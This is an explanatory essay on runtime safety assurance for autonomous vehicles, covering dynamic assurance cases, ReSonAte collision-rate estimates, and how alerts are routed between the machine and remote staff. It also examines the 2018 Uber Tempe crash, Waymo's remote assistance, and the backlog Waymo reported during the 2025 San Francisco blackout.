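Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, describe an underwater vehicle that does maintenance in an enclosed pond, where it could hit something or splash the people working nearby. A safety controller sits between the operator and the autopilot. One small part of the assurance case runs like this:

- *Claim:* when the vehicle senses a stationary obstacle close by, the safety controller tells the autopilot to enter a high-caution mode and slow to 0.1 metres a second.
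- *Assumption:* no human operator is steering.
- *Evidence:* the controller's design model contains the switch to high-caution mode, entering that mode sends the command to slow down, and a mathematical proof is meant to show that the controller cannot get stuck.

The claim also depends on the argument, made elsewhere in the case, that the sensors work. If a sensor reports an obstacle as 40 metres away when it is two metres away, the controller will do nothing, even though its design and the proof are correct.

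Engineers would normally support the sensor claim with failure rates calculated before launch. Wei and colleagues add a check that runs every 50 milliseconds while the vehicle operates. It tests whether the reported position, depth and speed of an obstacle fall within plausible ranges, such as 50 metres in each horizontal direction. A reading outside these ranges invalidates the sensor evidence and the claims that rest on it. The operator could then receive an assurance alert such as "Obstacle avoidance may not work, because the sensor readings are impossible".

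However, a sensor that had never sent anything would pass the range check, because the software's obstacle record starts with every value at zero and zeros are accepted. The record includes a time stamp, but the rule does not use it. Wei and colleagues tested the check on simulated readings. They designed it never to take control, so the vehicle's own software has to look up the result and decide what to do.

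Evaluation time limits how much of an assurance case a vehicle can recheck. In tests, evaluating 109 model elements took 0.1 seconds, twice the 50-millisecond interval, and evaluating 5,689 took 4.1 seconds. The vehicle would have to limit its rechecks to the few claims that depend on live data.

### Repairing the argument

A vehicle that changes its own settings can invalidate its assurance case without any fault. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) addresses this with a method called ENTRUST, demonstrated on an underwater survey vehicle and a currency-trading system. The survey vehicle must take at least 20 accurate measurements in every ten metres, and its sensors may use no more than 120 joules over that distance. When a sensor slows down, the software looks for a new speed and combination of sensors, verifies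 that they meet both requirements, and adds the result to the assurance case as new evidence.

If the software finds no suitable settings within two seconds, the vehicle stops and waits until the software finds some or an operator sends instructions. In the trading system, the software skips the order after the same two seconds. The problem therefore reaches a person only after the software has failed to solve it and the system is in a state where waiting does little harm. This works well for a survey vehicle, although Calinescu and colleagues point out that an operator can be impossible to reach during a mission, so the wait may be long. A taxi that stopped in a traffic lane after every failed search, however, would create a new hazard.

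In their November 2025 continuous-assurance framework, Abeywickrama and colleagues plan for claims that software cannot repair so quickly. The framework reopens a claim when an assumption fails, and would also give claims a confidence score and reopen any that fell below a minimum, such as 0.95. Engineers record beforehand what it would cost to renew the evidence for each claim. After a change, they sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and rank the invalid and uncertain ones by that cost and by importance to safety.

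That ranking is for planning engineering work, since an operator responsible for a moving vehicle doesn't need to know the cost of a new proof. The framework does not specify how to weigh cost against importance, so cheap repairs could be ranked ahead of an expensive but vital one. Abeywickrama and colleagues illustrate the framework with a robot that patrols a nuclear store. They have built only the design-time part, which reruns the verification and regenerates the argument when engineers change a requirement. They have not yet built the monitors and confidence scores.

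### ReSonAte: from a failed barrier to a collision rate

A reopened claim does not show how dangerous the situation has become. Mud on one of three cameras and a failed emergency brake might each invalidate a claim about avoiding collisions, but the brake matters far more when a pedestrian steps into the road. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) calculates such differences in risk from a bow-tie diagram, a chart that safety engineers already use to study hazards.

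The left side of the diagram shows threats, which are common events that could lead to trouble. The knot in the middle is the "top event", the moment when control of the hazard is lost. The right side shows the consequences. Barriers lie along the lines on both sides, and each has some chance of stopping the sequence.

In the example of a self-driving car, the two threats are a pedestrian crossing the road (T1) and a vehicle in the car's path (T2). The car's main controller, a neural network, should slow the car for either, so it is the first barrier against each threat (B1 and B2). If it fails, the car approaches the obstruction at an unsafe speed, which is the top event. Automatic emergency braking (B3) is the last barrier before a collision.

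Let R be the rate of an event per minute, P the probability that a barrier holds, and s the current state, which covers known faults, the weather and the outputs of the monitors. Then

R(top event, given s) = R(T1, given s) × (1 − P(B1, given s)) + R(T2, given s) × (1 − P(B2, given s))

R(collision, given s) = R(top event, given s) × (1 − P(B3, given s))

The first line adds up the threats that get past the main controller, and the second includes only those that also get past the emergency brake. The monitors change the barrier probabilities while the car is driving. In the example, the main controller's chance of success depends on seven monitor outputs. Six are yes-or-no outputs, two for each of three cameras, showing whether the camera is blurred and whether it is blocked. The seventh is a running martingale anomaly score. The emergency brake uses radar, so its chance of success falls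 as rain gets heavier and drops to zero if the radar fails.

Here is the calculation with invented numbers. The car meets 0.4 pedestrians and 0.6 vehicles a minute, and the controller handles both equally well.

| Conditions | Controller succeeds | Brake succeeds | Top events per minute | Collisions per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Glare | 70% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.03 |
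| Glare and heavy rain | 70% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Glare and failed radar | 70% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

For the second row, the first line of the formula gives 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.30, and the second gives 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.03. The safety engineers set a maximum acceptable rate for each severity of event. If the limit for collisions were 0.02 a minute, the glare would push the rate above it, and the claim that the collision risk is acceptable would no longer hold. The system could then raise an assurance alert or put the vehicle in a safe state. As safe states, Hartsell and colleagues suggest stopping the car or bringing an underwater vehicle to the surface.

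The rates also put alerts from different vehicles on one scale. A taxi with a failed radar in glare would have ten times the rate of a taxi with glare alone, so it would rank first even if the other had a higher anomaly score. This factor does not reflect speed, though, because ReSonAte does not yet update its estimate of collision severity.

### How far to trust the rate

Hartsell and colleagues tested the car in CARLA, a driving simulator, adding rain, bright light, blur and blocked cameras. Over 608 simulated scenes, it averaged 0.829 collisions a minute. To test whether ReSonAte's changing rate predicted the collisions better than a fixed rate, the researchers compared log-likelihoods, which measure how probable the observed collisions are under each set of rates. The changing rate did better, scoring −709.8 against −740.7 for the fixed rate (closer to zero is better).

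That is strong evidence that the changing rate carries information, especially since the researchers gave the fixed rate an advantage by setting it, in hindsight, to the true average. But the gain per scene was modest. Across 608 scenes, the changing rate gave what happened about 5 per cent more probability, on average, than the fixed rate did. The changing rate also tended to be too high when it exceeded one collision a minute.

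A car that crashes 50 times an hour produces plenty of data, but a real taxi must crash at a tiny fraction of that rate, and its serious failures come from rare combinations of faults and conditions. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that random simulations would seldom include these combinations and propose searching for them deliberately in future work. They compared estimated rates with collisions, but did not test how many alerts a particular limit would have raised or how many would have been useful.

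The barrier probabilities are themselves estimates. To study one barrier, the researchers ran simulations that contained only the threat it should stop. For each yes-or-no condition, such as a blurred left camera, they counted the scenes with that condition (n) and those in which the barrier failed (k), and computed

P(barrier holds) = 1 − (k + 1) / (n + 2)

The added numbers keep the estimate away from 0 and 100 per cent when data are few. With 20 scenes and no failures, the estimated chance of failure is 1/22, or 4.5 per cent. A single failure would raise it to 9.1 per cent and double the collision rate on that line of the diagram. One chance failure in simulation could therefore determine whether a taxi stays within its limit. ReSonAte reports a single figure without a margin of error, but its designers plan to add margins.

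They next combine the conditions. For two of them, say a clear left camera and a clear right one, the formula amounts to

P(holds, given both) = P(holds, given the first) × P(holds, given the second) / P(holds overall)

This assumes that the conditions are independent, both in general and among the cases where the barrier holds. If the barrier holds 90 per cent of the time overall and 96 per cent of the time with either camera clear, the formula gives 0.96 × 0.96 / 0.90, or 102 per cent. That result is impossible, so the assumption must be wrong, but the same error could go unnoticed when the result is plausible.

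Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities together needs a similar assumption, that the barriers share no cause of failure beyond the conditions in the diagram. The engineers included rain, but the assumption fails if there is a shared cause nobody thought of, such as a loose power connector that feeds both the cameras and the radar. Suppose two barriers each fail 10 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, both fail together 1 per cent of the time. If a shared fault accounts for half of each barrier's failures, they fail together 5.3 per cent of the time, and the calculated collision rate is less than a fifth of the true one.

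The researchers also tried ReSonAte on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. When one thruster lost power after 45 seconds, the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25. The vehicle then redistributed the work among its thrusters, and the estimate fell to 0.15. These results are preliminary, and the researchers had not yet checked the estimates against many runs. They do show a weakness of simple alert limits. An alert set at 0.2 would appear and clear within moments, although the vehicle still had a damaged thruster and a higher collision risk than at the start.

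### Switching before the limit

A collision rate can also trigger runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches from a complex main function, such as a neural network, to a simpler backup that engineers can verify thoroughly. Brat and Pai (2023) explain in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of recommendations for NASA, that the backup may offer a reduced service. A taxi's backup might be able to brake and pull over but not finish the journey.

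The monitor has to switch to the backup before the limit is reached, because the backup needs time and space to work. A taxi at 50 kilometres an hour that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop. If the monitor and the brakes together take half a second to react, the taxi covers another 7 metres, so the monitor must switch while the obstacle is still at least 23 metres away. Monitors can add noticeably to that reaction time. ReSonAte's own calculation takes only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that feed it lengthened each processing cycle of the simulated car from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. A taxi at that speed would travel three metres during the longer cycle.

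With so little time, the operator usually has to learn about the switch afterwards. If a few seconds are available, the system can warn a person first. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, used on military aircraft, alerts the pilot that the aircraft is about to hit the ground and takes control if the pilot does not respond. The pilot can act until the last moment at which the aircraft can still pull up by itself. This suits a pilot who is already in the cockpit and following the flight, but a remote operator with three vehicles would first have to find out which one was in trouble.

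Brat and Pai recommend that conditions which disable the main function should not also disable the monitor or the backup. The loose connector is an example of the same problem. If the backup steers using the same camera as the neural network and glare blinds that camera, the backup offers little protection, whatever the monitor does. They also recommend that engineers verify the backup from every state in which it might take over.

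Brat and Pai disagree in part with ASTM F3269-21, an industry standard on the same design, which supports putting runtime assurance around functions that have not gone through the traditional checks on aircraft software. They would keep those checks for the main function, because the parts can interact in harmful ways even if the monitor and backup each work. Their position is safer for a fleet, since a weak main controller would cause frequent switches to the backup, and each switch slightly disturbs traffic.

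A monitor tuned to switch to the backup early will sometimes switch unnecessarily. Brat and Pai accept that a more safety-critical function may justify more false warnings. The acceptable number depends on whether the backup's action is harmless. For example, unnecessary hard braking on a busy road can cause a rear-end collision.

### Who gets the alert

None of these papers gives a general rule for dividing alerts among the machine, the remote operator and the safety engineers, but together they suggest one. What follows is a synthesis, and its times are invented. The machine must act by itself if

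time to hazard < delivery time + human response time + execution time

Delivery time is how long the alert takes to reach the operator's screen. Human response time runs from then until the operator sends a decision, including any wait while she finishes with another vehicle. Execution time is how long the vehicle takes to receive the decision and carry it out. If there is enough time for all three, the service should ask the operator for a decision. If an assumption is slowly becoming less valid and no single vehicle faces a deadline, the alert should go to safety engineers.

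Suppose delivery takes 1 second, the operator's response 20 seconds and execution 3 seconds, for a total of 24.

| Alert | Time to hazard | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Glare hides an obstacle 42 metres ahead of a taxi at 50 kilometres an hour | 3 seconds | The taxi brakes and then tells the operator |
| A side radar fails on the way to a junction where the assurance case assumes that it works | 90 seconds | The remote operator chooses another route or approves a stop |
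| The fleet's cameras miss slightly more traffic cones each week | No fixed deadline | Safety engineers investigate and may keep the fleet out of roadworks |

The second alert needs its own time limit. If the taxi requires ten seconds to pull over safely, it can wait 80 seconds for an answer and must then stop by itself. The operator should see that countdown. Her workload can also change where the alert should go. If she is busy with two other vehicles and cannot look at the message for another 80 seconds, the total rises to 104 seconds, and the machine or a colleague must handle the same radar failure instead.

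A designer should use a slow response time rather than an average one, because the slowest responses can take much longer than the typical one, as they did on the hospital ward that Bonafide and colleagues filmed. A rule based on the median response time would send half of the borderline alerts to someone who would answer too late.

Many hazards have no countdown. Glare makes a collision more likely without fixing the moment when it would happen, and ReSonAte accordingly produces a rate instead of a time. The chance of at least one collision while the vehicle waits for an answer is

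1 − e^(−rate × waiting time)

If the company accepts at most a 1 per cent chance of a collision, the rates in the earlier table allow a wait of about two minutes in clear conditions, 20 seconds in glare, and two seconds in glare with a failed radar. The operator takes 24 seconds in total, which is slightly too slow for the taxi in glare. But the taxi could slow down first, which lowers the collision rate, and then ask her. In many cases, the machine's best first action may be one that gives a human more time to decide.

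The rule depends on estimates that can be wrong, and the errors are not equally harmful. If the service overestimates the time available, it leaves a hazard with a person who cannot respond in time, whereas if it underestimates the time, the vehicle stops when it could have consulted the operator. This is a reason to favour an automatic response when stopping is safe, but the vehicle may be on a level crossing or in front of an ambulance. The alert's value to the operator is a separate question, since she may have plenty of time to respond to an alert that isn't worth interrupting her for.

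### What developers reported doing

Developers have more often left the problem to the operator. Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025), in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, asked how projects handled errors and violations by autonomous components at runtime. The 34 respondents could choose more than one answer.

| Response to a violation | Share |
|---|---|
| Notify the human operator | 30% |
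| Hand control to the operator | 20% |
| Take autonomous action | 16% |
| Respond autonomously and adapt the mission | 14% |
| Treat it like a system failure | 14% |
| Take control away from the operator | 3% |

The shares add up to nearly 100%, so they are probably shares of all choices, not of respondents. If so, half of the choices involved telling an operator or giving her control. The question did not cover how much time she would have or whether she was watching one system or several.

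The survey was published in 2025, but its answers date from April to June 2019. Space projects accounted for 40 per cent of respondents and cars for 9 per cent, and 12 per cent of the autonomous components used machine learning. The results mainly describe spacecraft and aircraft software shortly before neural networks became common in vehicles, and developers of driverless taxis might answer quite differently today.

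In the same survey, developers reported moderate or major difficulty with human-computer interaction for only 9 per cent of components, compared with 67 per cent for system complexity. Their operators may have had few problems, or developers may seldom hear about them, because the software is considered successful if a message reaches the right screen, whether or not anybody understands it.

### Surprised operators

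An operator who learns only afterwards that the vehicle has switched controllers may misread what it is doing. For example, she might approve a path around debris just as a taxi's backup controller takes over and brakes. Her approval has no effect, so she sends it again. If the main controller then resumes control and carries out the stored command, the taxi moves off when she no longer expects it to.

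The nuclear robot designed by Abeywickrama and colleagues ignores operator commands in two of its three modes, so that an operator can't override a safety response by mistake. In the first of these modes, it slows down because radiation has passed one threshold. In the second, radiation has passed another threshold, and the robot halts until someone retrieves it. To an operator at a desk, a robot that ignores commands looks the same as one with a broken radio link, so the alert has to report the mode, the reason for it and the commands that still work. Once the robot has halted, the alert should also go to the team that can retrieve it, because the operator can do nothing more.

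Repeated switching would be even more confusing. If a taxi's estimated collision rate hovered around its limit of 0.02 per minute, control could pass back and forth every few seconds, much as the drone over the river alternated between landing and climbing. Brat and Pai require the switching to be stable. A deadband, long used to stop tank alarms from flickering, would help. The backup could take over at 0.02 and return control only after the rate had stayed below 0.01 for a while.

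These remedies are plausible, but the papers on the four assurance systems report no trials of them with operators. Their evaluations cover software, models and simulated vehicles, so they cannot show how long an operator needs to understand an unexpected switch, which is one of the times the routing rule requires.

### Slow erosion

Some assumptions fail too gradually for any single vehicle to raise an urgent alert. In *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues track such assumptions for Troupe, a NASA project to build a group of rovers that map their surroundings together. A rover with a wrong position estimate may hit something or get stuck. Its position readings are noisy, so software smooths them with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements. Very large errors in the readings can corrupt the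 filter's estimate, so one check discards readings beyond fixed limits and another looks for impossible movements.

The engineers initially estimated that each check would catch 99 per cent of the large errors it was meant to stop, and planned to revise that figure during operation. Monitors on the rovers send their results to the ground control software, which tracks measures such as the number of position errors detected and the recent trend. If a check faces 1,000 large errors and catches 99 per cent, ten reach the filter. If it actually catches 97 per cent, 30 do, and the risk from that source is three times the estimate, even though the check still looks good and no rover has hit anything. An alert about this is useful to an engineer but not to the person driving the rovers that afternoon.

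A count of detected errors alone cannot establish the 97 per cent, because it leaves out the errors that the check missed. The count might rise because the sensor is getting worse, the check is getting better, or the rovers are driving more. The engineers would need an independent record of each rover's true position for at least a sample of its journeys.

NASA is developing the same idea for airlines on a much larger scale. *Gap Analysis for the Development of an IASMS for Commercial Aviation Operations* (Stephens and Oza, 2025) describes an "in-time" safety management system that would monitor aircraft, weather, airports and traffic control, assess the data for anomalies and trends, and mitigate hazards that reach a safety threshold. It would also check that the mitigations worked, which corresponds to updating the barriers in a bow-tie diagram. The project began in fiscal year 2024 and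 aims to produce a prototype by fiscal 2028. A NASA-commissioned research roadmap places automated mitigation between 2035 and 2040, so for now people would still decide what to do about most of the trends the system found.

Stephens and Oza also summarise a study of large American airlines by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, which found that their safety programmes mainly collect data on failures. The study recommends recording successes as well, mostly so that airlines can learn from crews who handle disruptions well. Barrier calculations also need those records, because an airline or taxi company that logs only failures cannot work out how often a barrier fails when it has to act. Ten failures of an emergency brake are much more alarming if the brake had to act 20 times than if it had to act 20,000 times.

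## Driverless cars send their doubts to remote staff, 2018 to 2026

Under the routing rule above, a machine must act when a person would have too little time to respond. In March 2018, a test car in Tempe, Arizona, relied on the woman in its driver's seat to handle an emergency, but alerted her only a fifth of a second before it hit and killed a pedestrian. Driverless taxis have nobody in that seat, so they must handle emergencies alone and send remote staff only the questions that can wait. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, remote staff received more of these questions than they could answer promptly.

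### One second in Tempe

Uber was testing a self-driving Volvo at night, with one operator on board to take over if necessary. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle |
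| 5.2 | 45 | The laser sensor detects an unknown object, which the software treats as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 | The classification changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | 44 | An unknown object is partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43 | A bicycle is fully in the car's path, and steering round it is no longer possible |
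| 0.2 | 40 | An alert sounds |
| 0.02 | 39 | The operator takes the wheel |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been. It tracked her for more than four seconds without predicting that she would walk in front of the car.

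At 1.2 seconds the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. The software then began "action suppression", a one-second delay in braking while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but she received no alert that it had begun. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

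After the wait, the car would brake hard if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had ruled out hard braking that would only make an impact less severe.

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. She took the wheel almost as soon as the alert sounded, but braked only after the impact. Nineteen minutes earlier, the car had alerted her that its self-driving system was disengaging, and she had taken control three seconds later. To give her the same three seconds before the crash, the final alert would have had to sound nearly three seconds earlier than it did.

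The one-second wait is an on-delay, like the one on the tank alarm, and it took up five-sixths of the time between the detection of the emergency and the impact. Removing the wait alone would have changed little, because the alert would have sounded 1.2 seconds before the crash, still too late for a three-second response, and Uber's rule would still have prevented hard braking.

By a rough calculation, removing that rule as well would have cut the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Without that limit, braking at the full 7 metres per second squared from the start of the wait would have cut it to about 17 mph.

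The software had already lost most of the useful time while it was changing its classification of the pedestrian. Uber later ran the crash data through newer software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it, early enough for an ordinary, gentle stop. Uber ran this simulation itself, using a crash its engineers had already studied, so the result doesn't show how the new software would handle another unexpected pedestrian.

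Uber had some reason to worry about unnecessary braking. Its records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents with test cars in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say whether needless braking caused any of these. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it dropped the wait before braking, allowed hard braking to soften a collision and let braking force build four times as quickly. It reported no increase in hard braking for false hazards. But the cars were then driving at no more than 25 mph, at first on a one-mile loop, so this result is weak evidence of how they would brake on a road with a 45 mph limit.

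The other safeguard was the operator. Uber had recently stopped sending a second operator in each car, and the NTSB found that this had increased the demands on the remaining one. The company could review recordings of its operators but rarely did. It relied on the operator to catch emergencies the software could not handle, but the filter against false alarms delayed her warning until just before the crash.

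### What a Waymo car asks

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, gives its remote staff a very different role. It described their work in February 2026, after US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies about the staff who help their vehicles remotely. Markey's office published the seven replies as one document, which opens with Interiano (2026), *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, from a driverless truck company.

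According to Waymo's letter, a car sends a request when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if the car could confidently proceed without it. Software passes the request to an available agent qualified for that type of question. For the simplest requests, the agent checks whether the car is occupied or clean, and for harder ones, suggests a path round an obstacle.

Agents respond to requests from cars rather than monitoring a set of them for problems. An agent usually answers within seconds, then returns to a shared pool to receive the next request, which may come from a different car. A car keeps driving or stays stopped while it waits for an answer.

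To answer well, an agent needs to see the scene. Waymo's letter gives little detail about what its agents see on screen, but Zoox and Motional describe their displays. According to Zoox's letter, its staff can see and hear what the vehicle's sensors pick up, and can also see the vehicle's planned next move. Motional's agents have the outside cameras and sensors but no view of the cabin. The car also sends them a proposed plan, which they can approve or replace. Such a request is more useful than an alert that reads "Unfamiliar input, score 0.93", because the agent receives a question, the evidence and at least one possible answer.

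Remote staff's answers are advice, and Waymo says that its cars keep checking the road after an answer arrives and refuse a suggested path if conditions have made it unsafe. In one of its public examples, an agent proposed a route that a cyclist was about to enter, so the car waited until the cyclist had gone. Waymo tests this ability to refuse with every software release.

Waymo's cars send requests before they are certain they need help, and Waymo says they resolve a "vast majority" of these before any agent has replied. Asking early shortens the wait for passengers when the car does need help. But if an agent has already opened the picture when the car finds its own answer, the request was a nuisance alert. Waymo does not say how much of its agents' time is spent on these alerts.

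A separate team in the United States handles collisions, the police and towing. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian*, a preliminary report by the NTSB, describes an example. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old ran out between stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California, into the path of a Waymo car doing 17 mph. The car had to brake within a fraction of a second and did so without human help, but it struck the child, who had minor injuries. An agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb.

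Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty around the world at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provided more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 vehicles per agent. By the fan-out formula, if a request takes 30 seconds, one agent can serve 43 vehicles only if each vehicle goes at least 21 minutes between requests.

By November 2026, Waymo's fleet had grown to 4,488 driverless vehicles, all covered by a recall that month (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). With the same number of agents, each would have 64 vehicles. Waymo expects requests per mile to keep falling, so its staff would not need to grow as fast as its fleet.

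### What seven companies told a senator

Senator Edward J. Markey wanted to know how often vehicles request help, how long an answer takes and who gives it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by his office, reports what his staff learned from the letters and follow-up questions. The delays in the table below are one-way signal travel times between the vehicle and the agent.

| Company | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Where remote staff work | Can staff move the vehicle directly? |
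|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania | No |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140, at worst 500 | Michigan | No |
| Motional | 300 to the agent, 80 back | Nevada | No |
| Nuro | 200 | United States | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Texas, California | Yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort |
| Waymo | 150 for US staff, 250 for overseas staff | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Only at 2 mph, to get a stopped car onto the shoulder; not yet used on the road |
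| Zoox | At worst 333 | United States | No |

Senator Edward J. Markey's office treats these delays as a serious danger, noting that signals take two-thirds longer to reach Waymo's overseas staff than its American staff. The difference is a tenth of a second, in which a car at 30 mph travels 1.3 metres. That would matter to someone steering the car remotely, and the research Markey's office cites on the dangers of delay is about remote driving. It matters much less when the car is stationary and staff are being asked whether a road is closed. Motional says its requests typically come from vehicles that are stopped or moving very slowly.

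A longer delay can arise before any agent sees the request. Markey had also asked for the average and longest times between a vehicle's request and a person starting work on it. Waymo replied that the average time to a complete answer was "a matter of seconds". It did not give the longest time, which would have shown how the service copes when many cars need help at once.

All seven companies declined to reveal how often their vehicles request help. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve most requests themselves. May Mobility argued that companies count requests differently, so comparing their figures could be misleading. Markey's office replied that the public can't judge how autonomous the vehicles are without the figures.

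The companies are right that a high rate of requests need not mean bad driving, since a cautious car may send many requests and be safer for it. Judging whether 70 agents are enough still requires the number of requests in the busiest hour, the time each one takes and the longest waits. Waymo says it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing. A regulator could examine such figures without making them public.

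Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote sessions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by 2026. The company attributes the drop to better avoidance software. But it did not publish the total number of sessions, so these shares don't show whether that number fell.

About half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Markey's office objected that people who influence cars on American roads should have passed an American driving test. Waymo replied that it trains these agents in the road rules of the places its cars serve, and that only staff in the United States handle the most complex events.

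The companies also described what happens if nobody answers. Interiano says an Aurora truck should remain safe without a reply and would, for example, pull off the motorway. Motional's vehicles stay in a safe state until nearby staff can reach them. Only Zoox described a way to prevent overload. It monitors its agents' workload in real time and can move work to another centre, call in more staff or offer passengers fewer taxis.

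### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Police officers directed traffic at some junctions, and the city's emergency department advised residents to stay at home.

Waymo's cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. They can do this alone, but sometimes they also ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and that they worked well in smaller power cuts. During a larger power cut, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day. A spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

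Waymo paused the service and directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Waymo says this kept the cars from adding further to the traffic or obstructing emergency vehicles at the peak of the recovery. In its account, it does not say whether stopped cars had already delayed any fire engine or ambulance, how many requests there were, how many cars stopped or how long the waits were.

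The company blames the gridlock mainly on the outage and the number of failed traffic lights. That is plausible, since human drivers had to cross the same junctions. But a car that waits for confirmation at a failed light has stopped in one of the worst places to do so, and it may block the cars behind it.

For a single car, the confirmation was a sensible precaution, because making a passenger wait an extra ten seconds while a person checks an unusual junction does little harm. Waymo had introduced the confirmation when few of its cars could reach dark junctions at the same time, and had not adapted it to a much larger fleet. The company said afterwards that it was refining the confirmations to match its current scale.

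### Seventy agents and a queue

The published figures are too few to reconstruct the backlog, but a calculation with assumed rates shows how it can form. If all 70 agents can answer any request and each answer takes 30 seconds (a guess based on Waymo's "matter of seconds"), one agent can answer 120 requests an hour and the whole team can answer 8,400.

| Requests per hour | Agents needed | Change in backlog per hour |
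|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 25 | None |
| 8,400 | 70 | None, but with nobody to spare |
| 14,000 | 117 | 5,600 more |

At 3,000 requests an hour, most agents are free and a car hardly ever waits for one. At 14,000 requests an hour, the team falls behind by 93 requests a minute. After ten minutes, a new request is behind more than 900 others and waits nearly seven minutes. After an hour, it would wait 40 minutes. If the rate then dropped back to 3,000, the team would need another hour to clear the backlog.

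In reality the backlog would stop growing sooner, because a car that has stopped to wait for an answer does not reach the next junction and send another request. Suppose 1,000 cars are in the blackout area, and each would send 14 requests an hour if answers came promptly. The queue would settle within about ten minutes at roughly 400 stationary cars, each waiting about three minutes per request.

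The result depends heavily on the time per answer. A dark junction with a police officer in the middle and impatient drivers on all sides is harder to judge than a parked van. If each answer took two minutes, the same 70 agents could answer only 2,100 requests an hour, too few even for the ordinary load of 3,000. About 800 of the 1,000 cars would be waiting, for some 23 minutes each.

Waymo's one published count suggests that something like this happened. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, 70 agents could have handled them in 50 minutes, so the number of crossings alone cannot explain the backlog. The requests may have come in short bursts or taken much longer to answer, or only some of the agents may have been qualified to answer them. Cars may also have sent requests about blocked lanes and hand signals, and agents still had to serve other cities. The count also leaves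 out cars that never got across.

A company with good records of its own requests can still have too few staff. If each of 3,000 cars sends an average of one request an hour, for reasons unrelated to the other cars, such as a delivery van or a fallen branch, the random variations largely cancel out, and the hourly total would almost always lie between 2,850 and 3,150. A manager who planned for twice the average would seem very cautious and could go for years without seeing a queue.

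A power cut breaks the assumption behind that plan. Many cars request help with the same problem within minutes, so the total number of requests can jump to several times its usual level. Records from ordinary weeks contain almost no information about such a day. The surge resembles an alarm flood in a refinery, with cars in the same city in place of connected equipment.

Hiring enough agents for the worst day would be expensive. The company would need at least 117 agents on duty to handle 14,000 requests an hour, and 92 of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. It would still be short-staffed if answers took longer than planned.

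If one of Waymo's four centres loses its connection, software passes its work to the others. That doesn't help when all four are working but full. A shared pool can even spread delays from one city to another, because a car stuck behind a van in Phoenix may have to join the same queue as the cars at San Francisco's dark junctions.

### One answer for many cars

During a blackout, agents answer nearly the same question repeatedly, so grouping requests can reduce their workload much more than adding staff can. Suppose the 14,000 hourly requests concern 500 dark junctions. If an agent's answer about a junction applied to every Waymo car that arrived there in the next ten minutes, the team would need to give 3,000 answers an hour, which it can do comfortably.

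Only part of each question is common to all the cars, however. The traffic light stays dark for a while, but a car's turn to go lasts a few seconds and applies to that car alone. A grouped answer should therefore cover only the state of the light, and each car must still assess the traffic for itself. The answer also has to expire, or a car may follow it after the power has returned or a police officer has taken charge.

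One supervisor can also answer for the whole fleet by confirming with the electricity company which districts have lost power. Software then sends that information to every car, so most don't need to send a request. In the example, the backlog stops growing only if this prevents at least 40 per cent of requests. If it prevented 90 per cent, 12 agents could handle the remaining 1,400 requests an hour, which would presumably be the unusual cases worth a person's attention.

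Waymo chose this kind of remedy. After the blackout, it said it was giving its cars information about regional power failures so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for fire and police crews.

In signal detection terms, Waymo is raising the threshold at which a car asks for help. This reduces nuisance alerts but risks more misses, which here means junctions where a person would have noticed something the car had not. Waymo should be able to estimate that risk from its records of how often agents answered "no" to a confirmation request. If they almost never did, dropping most of the confirmations would add little risk. Waymo did not publish the figure.

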